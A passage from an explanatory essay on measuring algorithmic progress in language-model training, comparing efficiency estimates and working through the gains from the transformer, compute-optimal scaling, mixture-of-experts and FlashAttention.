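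Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large as the gain from recipes, but that is a ratio of two multipliers. On a logarithmic scale, data contributes about 1.9 times as much. The two gains also overlap. Their product is 44×, but changing both at once gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, though independence in scores evidently doesn't guarantee that compute savings will multiply.

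The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that large models can absorb far more poor text than small ones, which have little capacity to waste on it. They also think the main value of work on recipes was to make much larger training runs possible, which experiments this small would not show. Their collections contained mostly ordinary web text, so the experiment provides little evidence about artificial data or text written by paid experts.

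The importance of data also depends on how researchers measure performance. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, mostly from Wikipedia, and Byrnes argues that better training data improves this only slightly. Patel and Han used question-and-answer tests, where training on educational and factual text raises scores. Data could therefore account for most of the progress on benchmarks but much less of the progress in loss. Ho and colleagues' trend includes any data gains that affected the loss, so the human record contains work on data as well as algorithms.

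### Catching up and running costs

The fastest estimates measure how quickly developers can reproduce capabilities that already exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published one in December 2025, Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of a capability index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median line showed the compute falling 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most showed a 60-fold fall. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

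Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because later developers can learn from an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho's essay describes, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 percent of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the whole saving counts as an efficiency gain. Trends fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

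Ho's own best guess is that training efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80 percent range from 2× to 50×, though he says this guess might change from one day to the next. The estimate covers all training compute, including the reinforcement learning that now follows the main training run. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released nearly six years later, at the end of 2024. Ho finds a gain that large hard to explain by the models' designs, which are not very different, and thinks better data accounts for much of it.

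The cost of using AI is falling faster still. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75 percent score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

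These are the costs of running finished models, which also fall when chips get cheaper or companies cut their profit margins. In an earlier paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. By looking only at open models and removing the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that efficiency accounted for about 3× a year. The similarity to Ho and colleagues' 2.8× appears to be a coincidence. Byrnes attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation, since better large models make it possible to train better small ones.

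### A yardstick for AI-found gains

The table converts each rate into a halving time.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's correction, taken literally | Training compute for a fixed loss | 1.12× | 72 months |
| Patel and Han | Training compute for a fixed benchmark score, small models | 1.57× | 18 months |
| Gundlach, data fixed | Training compute for a fixed loss, GPT-2 scale | 1.61× | 17 months |
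| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 1.7× | 15 months |
| Gundlach, data included | Training compute, GPT-2 scale | 2.2× | 11 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for image classifiers | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed loss | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Amodei's guess | Training efficiency, including use of hardware | 4× | 6 months |
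| Ho's 2026 guess | All training compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Roodman | Cost of running a model at a fixed score | 13× | 3.2 months |
| MIRI | Training compute to catch up with an existing capability | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

The most suitable estimate for comparison is that the training compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every 8 months, a 2.83× improvement per year. Compute-equivalent gains are meant to measure the same quantity. The estimate covers the years up to 2023, before AI systems could contribute much to the research, so it is close to a purely human record. Faster estimates mostly describe catching up or running costs, and slower ones mostly come from small models that were transformers from the start.

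Halving times of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× down to 1.8× a year, are a reasonable range for testing how much a result depends on the assumed rate of progress. The range doesn't cover every serious estimate, but the choice of rate matters less for small gains than the spread suggests. A 1 percent cut in compute equals 3.5 days of progress at a halving time of 8 months, 2.2 days at 5 months and 6.2 days at 14. It would equal 1.6 days at the 10× a year that Ho now favours, and about two weeks at the 30 percent a year that Byrnes allows for newer learning algorithms.

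## What the transformer, compute-optimal scaling and mixture-of-experts were worth

A halving time of 8 months averages over improvements of very different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain up to 2023 by combining the gains from individual changes. They credit the move from the LSTM to the transformer with 352×, the corrected split between model size and data with 3.7×, and mixture-of-experts with about 2×. The other changes they include account for only about 1.3×.

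### From recurrence to attention

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time, and after each token it updates a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each update depends on the previous one, so the network can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the first 999, even on a chip that could process thousands of tokens at once. Information also has to be preserved through every update between the token where it appears and the token where it is needed. In "the keys that Anna left on the table are missing", the word "are" depends on "keys", seven words earlier.

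Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this recurrence. Their transformer, which they built for translation, connects tokens directly through an operation called self-attention:

1. The network turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of the other tokens, which gives each of them a relevance score.
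3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the values using those weights, and the result becomes the token's new representation.

For a whole text, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing so large that learning slows. When the model predicts the next word, a mask gives all later tokens a weight of zero.

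With self-attention, the model can use "keys" in a single step when it predicts "are". The formula also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a chip can process all the tokens of a training text together. Self-attention takes no account of word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a signal for each token's position.

For n tokens, each represented by m numbers, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n²m operations and a recurrent layer on the order of nm², so self-attention needs fewer operations only when n is smaller than m. Vaswani and colleagues used 512 numbers per token in their standard model, so for a 50-token sentence, a self-attention layer needed roughly a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer.

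Processing tokens in parallel saves time but not FLOP, so it doesn't count towards a gain measured in FLOP. But it made much larger training runs practical. Ho and colleagues say their estimate of the transformer's value may be too low for this reason.

### Earlier estimates of the transformer's gain

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's efficiency gain at 7.2× in their preprint (95 percent interval 3.3× to 45.7×) and 9.6× in the conference version (90 percent interval 4.3× to 34.5×). They compared 103 transformers with 127 other models by adding to their formula a term that lowers the loss by the same percentage for every transformer, whatever its size. The estimated gain therefore hardly changes with scale, rising in the preprint from 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2× at 10^25. If the transformer's advantage really grows with scale, this formula can't show it. Ho and colleagues also tried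 formulas in which the slopes of the scaling law could vary, and these predicted the data about equally well.

Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50×, using the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues had published. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and beat an English-to-German system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger one beat an English-to-French system that had taken 52 times as much. But both older systems were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, and they used convolutional networks instead of LSTMs. The single models in the same comparison took only about 3 to 7 times as much compute as the transformers that beat them. Those ratios are lower limits on the gain, since the transformers also translated better.

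Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, though this includes anything else that improved in those three years. Their result appears to be the source of the figure of about 60× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues, who quote Hernandez and Brown.

### The split between model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put both exponents at about 0.5. With 100 times more compute, a developer following Kaplan and colleagues would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both tenfold.

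Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and analysed them in three ways. They followed models of fixed size through training runs of different lengths, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted a formula to all the final losses. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of the best model size with compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute DeepMind had already used for Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

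The fitted formula helps explain the difference. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss due to limited model size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
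| Total loss that scaling could remove | 0.30 | 0.25 |

About five-sixths of Gopher's removable loss came from training on too little text. According to the formula, a model with the best split of compute between parameters and text could have matched Gopher with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of what Gopher used. This gain of about 4× is at the top of the 2 to 4× range that Ho and colleagues calculated for the largest models of the time.

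Kaplan and colleagues' error came partly from the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training and normally falls over a run. They used the same schedule for every model and took some of their losses from partway through a run. Loss at that point is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there, so shorter training looked less effective than it was. Most of their models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes part of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, which left out those that represent the vocabulary.

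*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication study, reports that other researchers have since confirmed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but one of their studies found that the best ratio depends on the data and is lower for better text.

Developers often exceed this ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the finished model. A smaller model trained for longer needs more compute to reach the same loss but less to run, so developers who choose one give up part of the saving in training compute. Reflection, for example, trained Beam on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, or 47 per parameter counting the inactive ones.

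### Activating only part of a model

In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a self-attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many networks of similar or smaller size, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one or two with the highest scores. A layer with 64 experts that uses two per token stores the parameters of all 64 but runs only those two and the router for each token.

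The model can therefore store much more information without needing many more FLOP per token. But it takes up much more memory, and tokens have to be passed between chips because the experts are on different ones. Developers also have to balance the load, because if the router sends nearly every token to the same few experts, the rest learn very little.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts at about 7×, based on the Switch Transformer, which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer developed at Google. A version with 7 billion parameters trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary 200-million-parameter model that used the same FLOP per token. A later mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeekMoE, matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute, a gain of 2.5×.

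Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts themselves, because it is hard to train at small scale. They settled on 2× after reviewing several other studies. The most careful comparisons, which give the ordinary model the best size for its budget, found gains of slightly or well under 2×. The 7× figure is probably higher because it comes from comparing models with equal FLOP per token, and a 200-million-parameter model may have been too small for the amount of training it got.

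It is also unclear whether the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with scale. Sanderson and colleagues think it is most valuable in very large models, where there is enough compute to train many experts. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite, though they suspect it underestimated the benefit because it trained every model on the same amount of text. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2× gain for a fixed number of experts. They note that researchers have since found better ways to increase that number, which may make the gain depend on scale.

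### Rebuilding the total from its parts

To compare architectures, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of several sizes on the same web text: LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers with four components replaced by older versions. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute increased. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

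They subtracted 1.9 from each loss as the part that scaling can't remove. The remaining loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, C^(−0.089) for retro transformers and C^(−0.093) for modern ones. They extended these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023. For the split between model size and data, they used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula instead of running new experiments. They calculated the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan and colleagues' rule exactly, and then the compute needed to reach that loss with the best split.

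The table gives the resulting breakdown, with each gain converted to time at a halving time of 8 months.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Log share | Time at the historical pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | 5.6 years |
| Corrected split between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | 15 months |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2× | 9% | 8 months |
| Other changes combined | 1.3× | 3% | 3 months |
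| Total | 3,360× | 100% | 7.8 years |

The transformer and compute-optimal scaling together account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The gain from the changes in the last row is small partly because Gundlach and colleagues reduced their estimate to allow for overlap.

Their 3.7× gain for the transformer is for a training run of about 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 frontier they take from Epoch AI's trend for notable models. That is low for a frontier, since Gopher used more than 50 times as much compute in 2021. For the largest models of 2023, the same curves would give the transformer a much bigger gain.

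### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 155× for models trained with around 10^18 FLOP and 3,360× at the 2023 frontier. Most of the difference comes from the modern transformer's scaling curve being steeper than the LSTM's. The transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest runs, but its advantage grows with scale. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, the advantage grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

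The corrected split is also worth more at larger scales. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules give almost the same loss at 10^19 FLOP, so the correction is worth nothing there, but it is worth 1.8× at 10^21, 3.4× at 10^22 and 7.3× at 10^23. Kaplan and colleagues' rule works well near the scales they tested but gets steadily worse beyond them, because it leaves larger models increasingly short of data.

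Real developers didn't follow that rule exactly. For Gopher's compute budget, the rule recommends a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on only 120 billion tokens, and correcting that choice would have improved efficiency by about 14×. DeepMind trained a much smaller model on more text, so the correction improved efficiency by only about 4×. Gundlach thinks developers may have trained other older models even less efficiently than the rule implies.

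This kind of progress depends on growth in compute as well as on new ideas. In an earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain at 6,930× for 2023 levels of compute and 21,400× for 2025 levels. Both estimates cover the same innovations, so larger training runs alone tripled the measured gain. A company that kept training models of the same size would have seen none of that increase.

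The choice of reference algorithm determines whether the increase looks like progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' series of mixture-of-experts models, for example, efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. The 63 percent correctly describes how much compute an LSTM would need, but nobody trains frontier LSTMs any more, so it is weak evidence of how fast researchers are now improving their methods.

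AI systems and their users usually measure gains against current code, whereas the transformer's 352× is a gain over a method that the field abandoned years ago, measured at a scale where that method works especially badly.

### How reliable the breakdown is

The 352× figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOP. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 10^25 FLOP, 100 million times as much as that run, to match a transformer at the 2023 frontier. Nobody knows whether the LSTM's curve stays straight over that range.

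Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, though that test also changes the results in the range they measured. Their own revision roughly halved the total, from the 6,930× that still appears in the abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML to the current 3,360×.

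Gundlach and colleagues may also have tuned the LSTMs less well than the transformers, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. For example, the recommended LSTM recipe uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, getting the same improvement from scale would take about 8 times as much compute, which equals the transformer's whole advantage in the smallest runs. If a better recipe also made the LSTM's loss fall faster as compute grows, the 352× estimate would shrink considerably.

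Other features of the experiments probably favour the LSTM. All the models processed text in stretches of 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues point out that transformers may have a larger advantage on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. The LSTMs also had a modern optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so the comparison leaves out any progress from those between 2012 and 2017.

Other studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite give mixed evidence. Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, in models that process speech. Another study compared several translation architectures, including an LSTM-transformer hybrid, and found little difference in how they scaled with data.

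The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows as loss falls is stronger than the evidence for its eventual size. In the earlier version of the experiments, the advantage grew from 6.3× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues tested both loss levels, so the growth doesn't depend on extrapolation. It also counts against Ho and colleagues' estimate of a nearly constant 7 to 10×, which came from a formula that could not have detected such growth.

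The disagreement affects how concentrated progress appears to have been. Ho and colleagues estimate gains of 9.6× from the transformer and at most 4× from compute-optimal scaling. Together, these make up at most about 37 percent of the 22,000× total on a logarithmic scale, so most progress would have come from other improvements. With Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the share stays high even if the extrapolation is badly wrong. It is about 85 percent at the low end of their range, 485×, if the other gains stay the same.

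Their total of 3,360× also falls short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) and many small innovations might explain the gap. One study they cite found that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68 percent. Ho and colleagues' total may also be too high, which would make the gap smaller. Even if the entire gap came from small improvements, the transformer and the corrected split would still account for 72 percent of the 22,000×.

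The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments missed some small improvements. The experiments predict a gain of 2.85× between 2019 and 2023, while Gundlach calculates that the speedrun's average rate would give 6.77× over the same period. He attributes part of the difference to tricks that suit only small models, but also thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations.

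Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer transformer components as having the same value at every scale, because the scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are close. If that difference is real and continues up to the 2023 frontier, those components would be worth about 1.7 times as much there as in the small runs. Their share of the total would rise from 3 percent to about 9 percent, still far below the transformer's.

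The breakdown stops in 2023, so it can't show whether progress is still so concentrated. It leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was worth as much as 10 times more training compute, which would make it another large change, though the models also cost much more to run.

### What a typical human improvement is worth

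Most improvements found by humans brought far smaller gains than the transformer did. The table lists gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured by changing one component at a time in a small transformer.

| Improvement | Gain | Time at the historical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× | under 17 days |
| Simpler rescaling of internal signals (RMSNorm) | 1.09× | 30 days |
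| Newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× | 55 days |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44× | 4.2 months |
| AdamW optimizer instead of the older SGD | 1.67× | 5.9 months |
| Rescaling signals before each step instead of after | 1.87× | 7.2 months |

The median gain on this list is about 1.3×, but the separate gains overlap. The four older components in the retro transformer together make it only 1.33× less efficient, an average of about 7 percent each, or 25 days of progress. The gains from individual records in the NanoGPT speedrun are smaller still. METR's 77 records together give a 31-fold speed-up, an average of about 4.6 percent per record, or 16 days of progress.

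These are much fairer comparisons for most AI-found gains than the transformer is. A 1 percent saving, worth 3.5 days of progress, is less than a quarter of an average speedrun record, and it would take about 580 such savings to equal the transformer's 352×. A researcher who saved 1 percent of a large company's training compute would have made a useful but modest contribution, and would not be judged against the transformer. Large changes like the transformer still belong in the total when calculating AI's share of all progress.

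Even the typical human gain leaves out the many ideas that didn't work, because Gundlach and colleagues chose innovations that the field had adopted and the speedrun counts only changes that broke the record. The same applies to AI-found gains, since companies are more likely to publish successful searches than failed ones. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the papers introducing an improvement gave significantly higher estimates of its gain than later papers or the team's own experiments did.

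Small tests can also miss an important idea. Sanderson and colleagues found that methods designed for large models hurt performance in models of about 50 million parameters but made little difference in models about twice that size. If an AI system today found an architecture whose advantage grows with scale, it might look like an ordinary improvement until someone trained it at a much larger scale.

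## FlashAttention and other gains that do not reduce the arithmetic

FlashAttention computes attention, the central operation of the transformer, several times faster than the method it replaced and gives the same result. It does slightly more arithmetic but saves time by moving less data. The speedup therefore does not appear directly in a trend measured in FLOP, although developers widely use FlashAttention to train large models.

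### How FlashAttention works

AI chips can often calculate faster than their main memory can supply numbers, so an operation that does little arithmetic on each number spends most of its time waiting for main memory. Nvidia's A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory. Its on-chip memory is roughly ten times as fast but holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the chip's 108 processing units.

Attention computes a relevance score for every pair of tokens, so a text of N tokens produces a table of N × N scores. In GPT-2, which reads 1,024 tokens at a time, each table holds about a million scores, 16 times as many numbers as the queries used to compute it. Before FlashAttention, the standard program wrote the table to main memory, read it back to convert the scores into weights, wrote the weights, and read them again to average the values.

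Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided storing the table by computing it in tiles:

1. The chip loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into on-chip memory.
2. It computes the scores for that tile only.
3. It uses them to update a running result for each query, then discards them.
4. It repeats this until every query has met every key.

The third step is the difficult one, because softmax divides each weight by a sum over the whole row of scores, and a tile holds only part of the row. The program therefore keeps three things for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of e^(score − m) so far (ℓ), and the weighted average of the values so far (O). It combines two blocks, 1 and 2, as follows:

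m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) ℓ₂

O = (e^(m₁ − m) ℓ₁ O₁ + e^(m₂ − m) ℓ₂ O₂) / ℓ

After the last block, O is exactly what the standard method would have produced, apart from rounding.

Training also has a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and uses the attention weights again. The standard method keeps these weights in main memory. FlashAttention keeps only m, ℓ and the output, and recomputes the weights tile by tile. This adds arithmetic but takes less time than fetching the weights.

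Dao and colleagues found that, for the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2 on an A100, FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention but had one-ninth of the main-memory traffic and ran 5.7 times as fast. They also proved that no exact attention method can make memory traffic grow more slowly than FlashAttention does for every size of on-chip memory. Later versions had to get most of their gains from something other than reducing this traffic.

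### How much faster training became

Attention is only part of training, so whole runs sped up by less than 5.7 times. The table gives the results on eight A100s.

| Model | Compared with | Training time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Nvidia's record in the MLPerf speed contest | 20.0 → 17.4 minutes | 1.15× |
| GPT-2 small | Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training program | 4.7 → 2.7 days | 1.7× |
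| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face, a popular software library | 9.5 → 2.7 days | 3.5× |
| GPT-2 medium | Megatron-LM | 11.5 → 6.9 days | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 medium | Hugging Face | 21.0 → 6.9 days | 3.0× |

The speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Megatron-LM already trained the small GPT-2 twice as fast as Hugging Face, so on a logarithmic scale, more than half of the 3.5× speedup came from replacing slow code that had a faster alternative. The gains of 1.15× and 1.7× better measure what FlashAttention added to code that was already well optimized.

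The gain also grows with the length of the text, because the number of scores grows with the square of that length. Dao (2023) found that FlashAttention-2, the improved version of the kernel, made training a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1.4 times as fast with texts of 2,000 tokens and 3.1 times as fast with texts of 8,000.

Longer texts had been impractical partly because the table of scores filled the chip's memory. FlashAttention's memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Dao and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 on 4,096 tokens at a time in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM needed with 1,024 at a time, and the loss fell from about 2.90 to 2.86. They also trained the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test of whether a model can tell if a path joins two points in an image presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels. Earlier transformers had either run out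 of memory or done no better than chance.

### Later versions

Each later version of FlashAttention raised the fraction of a chip's peak speed that attention achieves. The table shows each new version's highest figures, with speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Nvidia chip | Previous version on that chip | New version | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention: 25–40% of peak | FlashAttention-2 (2023): 73% | 230 |
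| H100 | FlashAttention-2: 35% | FlashAttention-3 (2024): 75% | 740 |
| B200 | FlashAttention-3: does not run | FlashAttention-4 (2026): 71% | 1,613 |

FlashAttention-2 divides the work better among the chip's processing units. It also reduces the number of operations other than matrix multiplication, each of which takes about 16 times as long on an A100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) used new features of the H100 to move data and calculate at the same time, and added support for 8-bit numbers.

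FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200 because, as PyTorch's developers explain, Nvidia replaced the matrix instructions it relied on. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia also more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but did not speed up the unit that computes exponentials. Softmax needs an exponential for every score, so this unit became a new bottleneck, taking as long as the matrix multiplications. FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials with polynomials on otherwise underused parts of the chip.

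FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library, but Nvidia then adopted many of its techniques and reached similar speeds. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on FlashAttention-4's speed by an average of 7.3 percent on the B200, though one of the four operations they timed became 1.5 percent slower.

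### Why a count of arithmetic misses it

Like any faster kernel, FlashAttention doesn't change the training compute that Ho and colleagues calculate from model size and data. It doesn't change the loss either, so a model trained with it looks the same in their dataset as one trained without it. It can affect their trend only indirectly, for example when a developer uses the saved time and memory to train on longer texts and gets a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also leaves it out.

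*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and nearly half of them save time, memory or money without saving FLOP. Barnett marks 13 as performing mathematically equivalent operations more efficiently, including FlashAttention and nine ways of dividing a training run among many chips. Three more use less precise numbers, which changes the results slightly but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Barnett did not estimate how large each gain was, so this count doesn't show what share of all progress is missing from the trend.

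Barnett also points out that a mathematically equivalent change needs no large training run to validate it, because the result is the same by construction. Researchers developed nine of the 36 innovations with negligible training compute. Mathematical equivalence also makes kernels well suited to automated search, since a program can compare the new output with the old and time both within seconds.

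### The ceiling on utilisation

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that gains of this kind can't keep compounding, because no chip can exceed 100 percent of its peak speed. If a training run achieves 40 percent of peak, perfect software would make it 2.5 times as fast on that chip. That equals less than 11 months of progress at Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months. The practical limit is lower, because Dao says well-optimised matrix multiplication reaches at most 80 to 90 percent of peak, which would leave a gain of 2 to 2.25×.

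The gain can be larger when the starting point is poor. Byrnes guesses that optimisation on fixed hardware might give a 20× gain over a careless first version, but only about 3× over one that has already had some months of work. An AI system that makes neglected code ten times faster may therefore have done only what a good engineer could do. It is harder to gain even a few percent on code that experts have tuned for years.

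Byrnes also argues that much of this work only keeps utilisation where it was, because each faster chip and larger cluster creates new bottlenecks. Utilisation figures in a reader's comment on the same post support him, since they do not rise steadily and the highest is less than twice the lowest. The comment lists 30 percent on a single chip in 2019 and, among large training runs, 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55 percent for ByteDance's MegaScale in 2024 and 39 percent for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025.

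FlashAttention's history fits this pattern. Between the A100 and the B200, attention became seven times as fast, but the chips' peak speed also rose sevenfold. After FlashAttention-2, two more rounds of expert work left utilisation at just over 70 percent.

### How the same gain gets counted twice

The cost of a training run depends on four quantities:

cost = FLOP × price per chip-hour / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

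Better learning algorithms reduce the amount of arithmetic needed, and better hardware has a lower price or a higher peak speed. A better kernel usually raises utilisation, the fraction of peak speed actually achieved. These gains can be multiplied together as long as each is counted only once.

Less precise number formats make it easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose a company trains with 16-bit numbers on H100s, which have a peak of about 1 quadrillion operations per second. It then moves to 8-bit numbers on B200s, which have a peak of 4.5 quadrillion at that precision. If utilisation stays at 40 percent, training becomes 4.5 times as fast. The new chips alone would have given 2.25× with 16-bit numbers, and the company's engineers gained the other 2× by making training work with 8-bit numbers. An analyst who takes the 4.5× from the chips' specifications and then multiplies it by the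 engineers' 2× as algorithmic progress would report 9×, twice the real gain.

Byrnes would count the whole 4.5× as hardware progress, because the gain looks to an outsider like a switch to faster chips. He suspects that Amodei's guess counts part of it a second time, as algorithmic progress. Crediting the engineers with their 2× is also reasonable, provided that the hardware term then uses only the 16-bit speeds.

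### New chips reopen the gap

The main reply to the ceiling argument is that every new chip raises the ceiling and needs new optimisation, so there is always more to gain. Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (2026) gives a recent example. The company's engineers ran matrix kernels they had tuned for the B200 unchanged on Nvidia's next chip, Vera Rubin. The kernels reached only 42 percent of peak speed for 4-bit numbers and 44 percent for 8-bit ones. The new chip could calculate twice as fast from the same instruction, but the old code couldn't supply it with numbers quickly enough. After the engineers reorganised the tiles and used the larger on-chip memory, the 4-bit kernel ran 1.5 times as fast and reached about 64 percent of peak.

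New number formats and model designs have the same effect. *FLAMIA* (2026), for example, describes 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training, partly built on FlashAttention-4. Models differ in the length of their queries and values, and Dao tuned the tile sizes of FlashAttention-2 by hand for each query length. Differences between chips of the same generation matter too. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels written for Nvidia's consumer chips can't make full use of the data-centre chips of the same generation.

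The reply shows that kernel work won't run out, but not that its gains accumulate. Retuning for a new chip mostly recovers efficiency that the old code lost on that chip. This still matters a lot, since without FlashAttention-3 an H100 would run attention at about half the speed. But it is better described as work needed to benefit from new hardware than as a separate source of exponential progress. An AI system that took over this work would mainly shorten the time before a new chip reached the usual efficiency.

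### A fair comparison needs two ledgers

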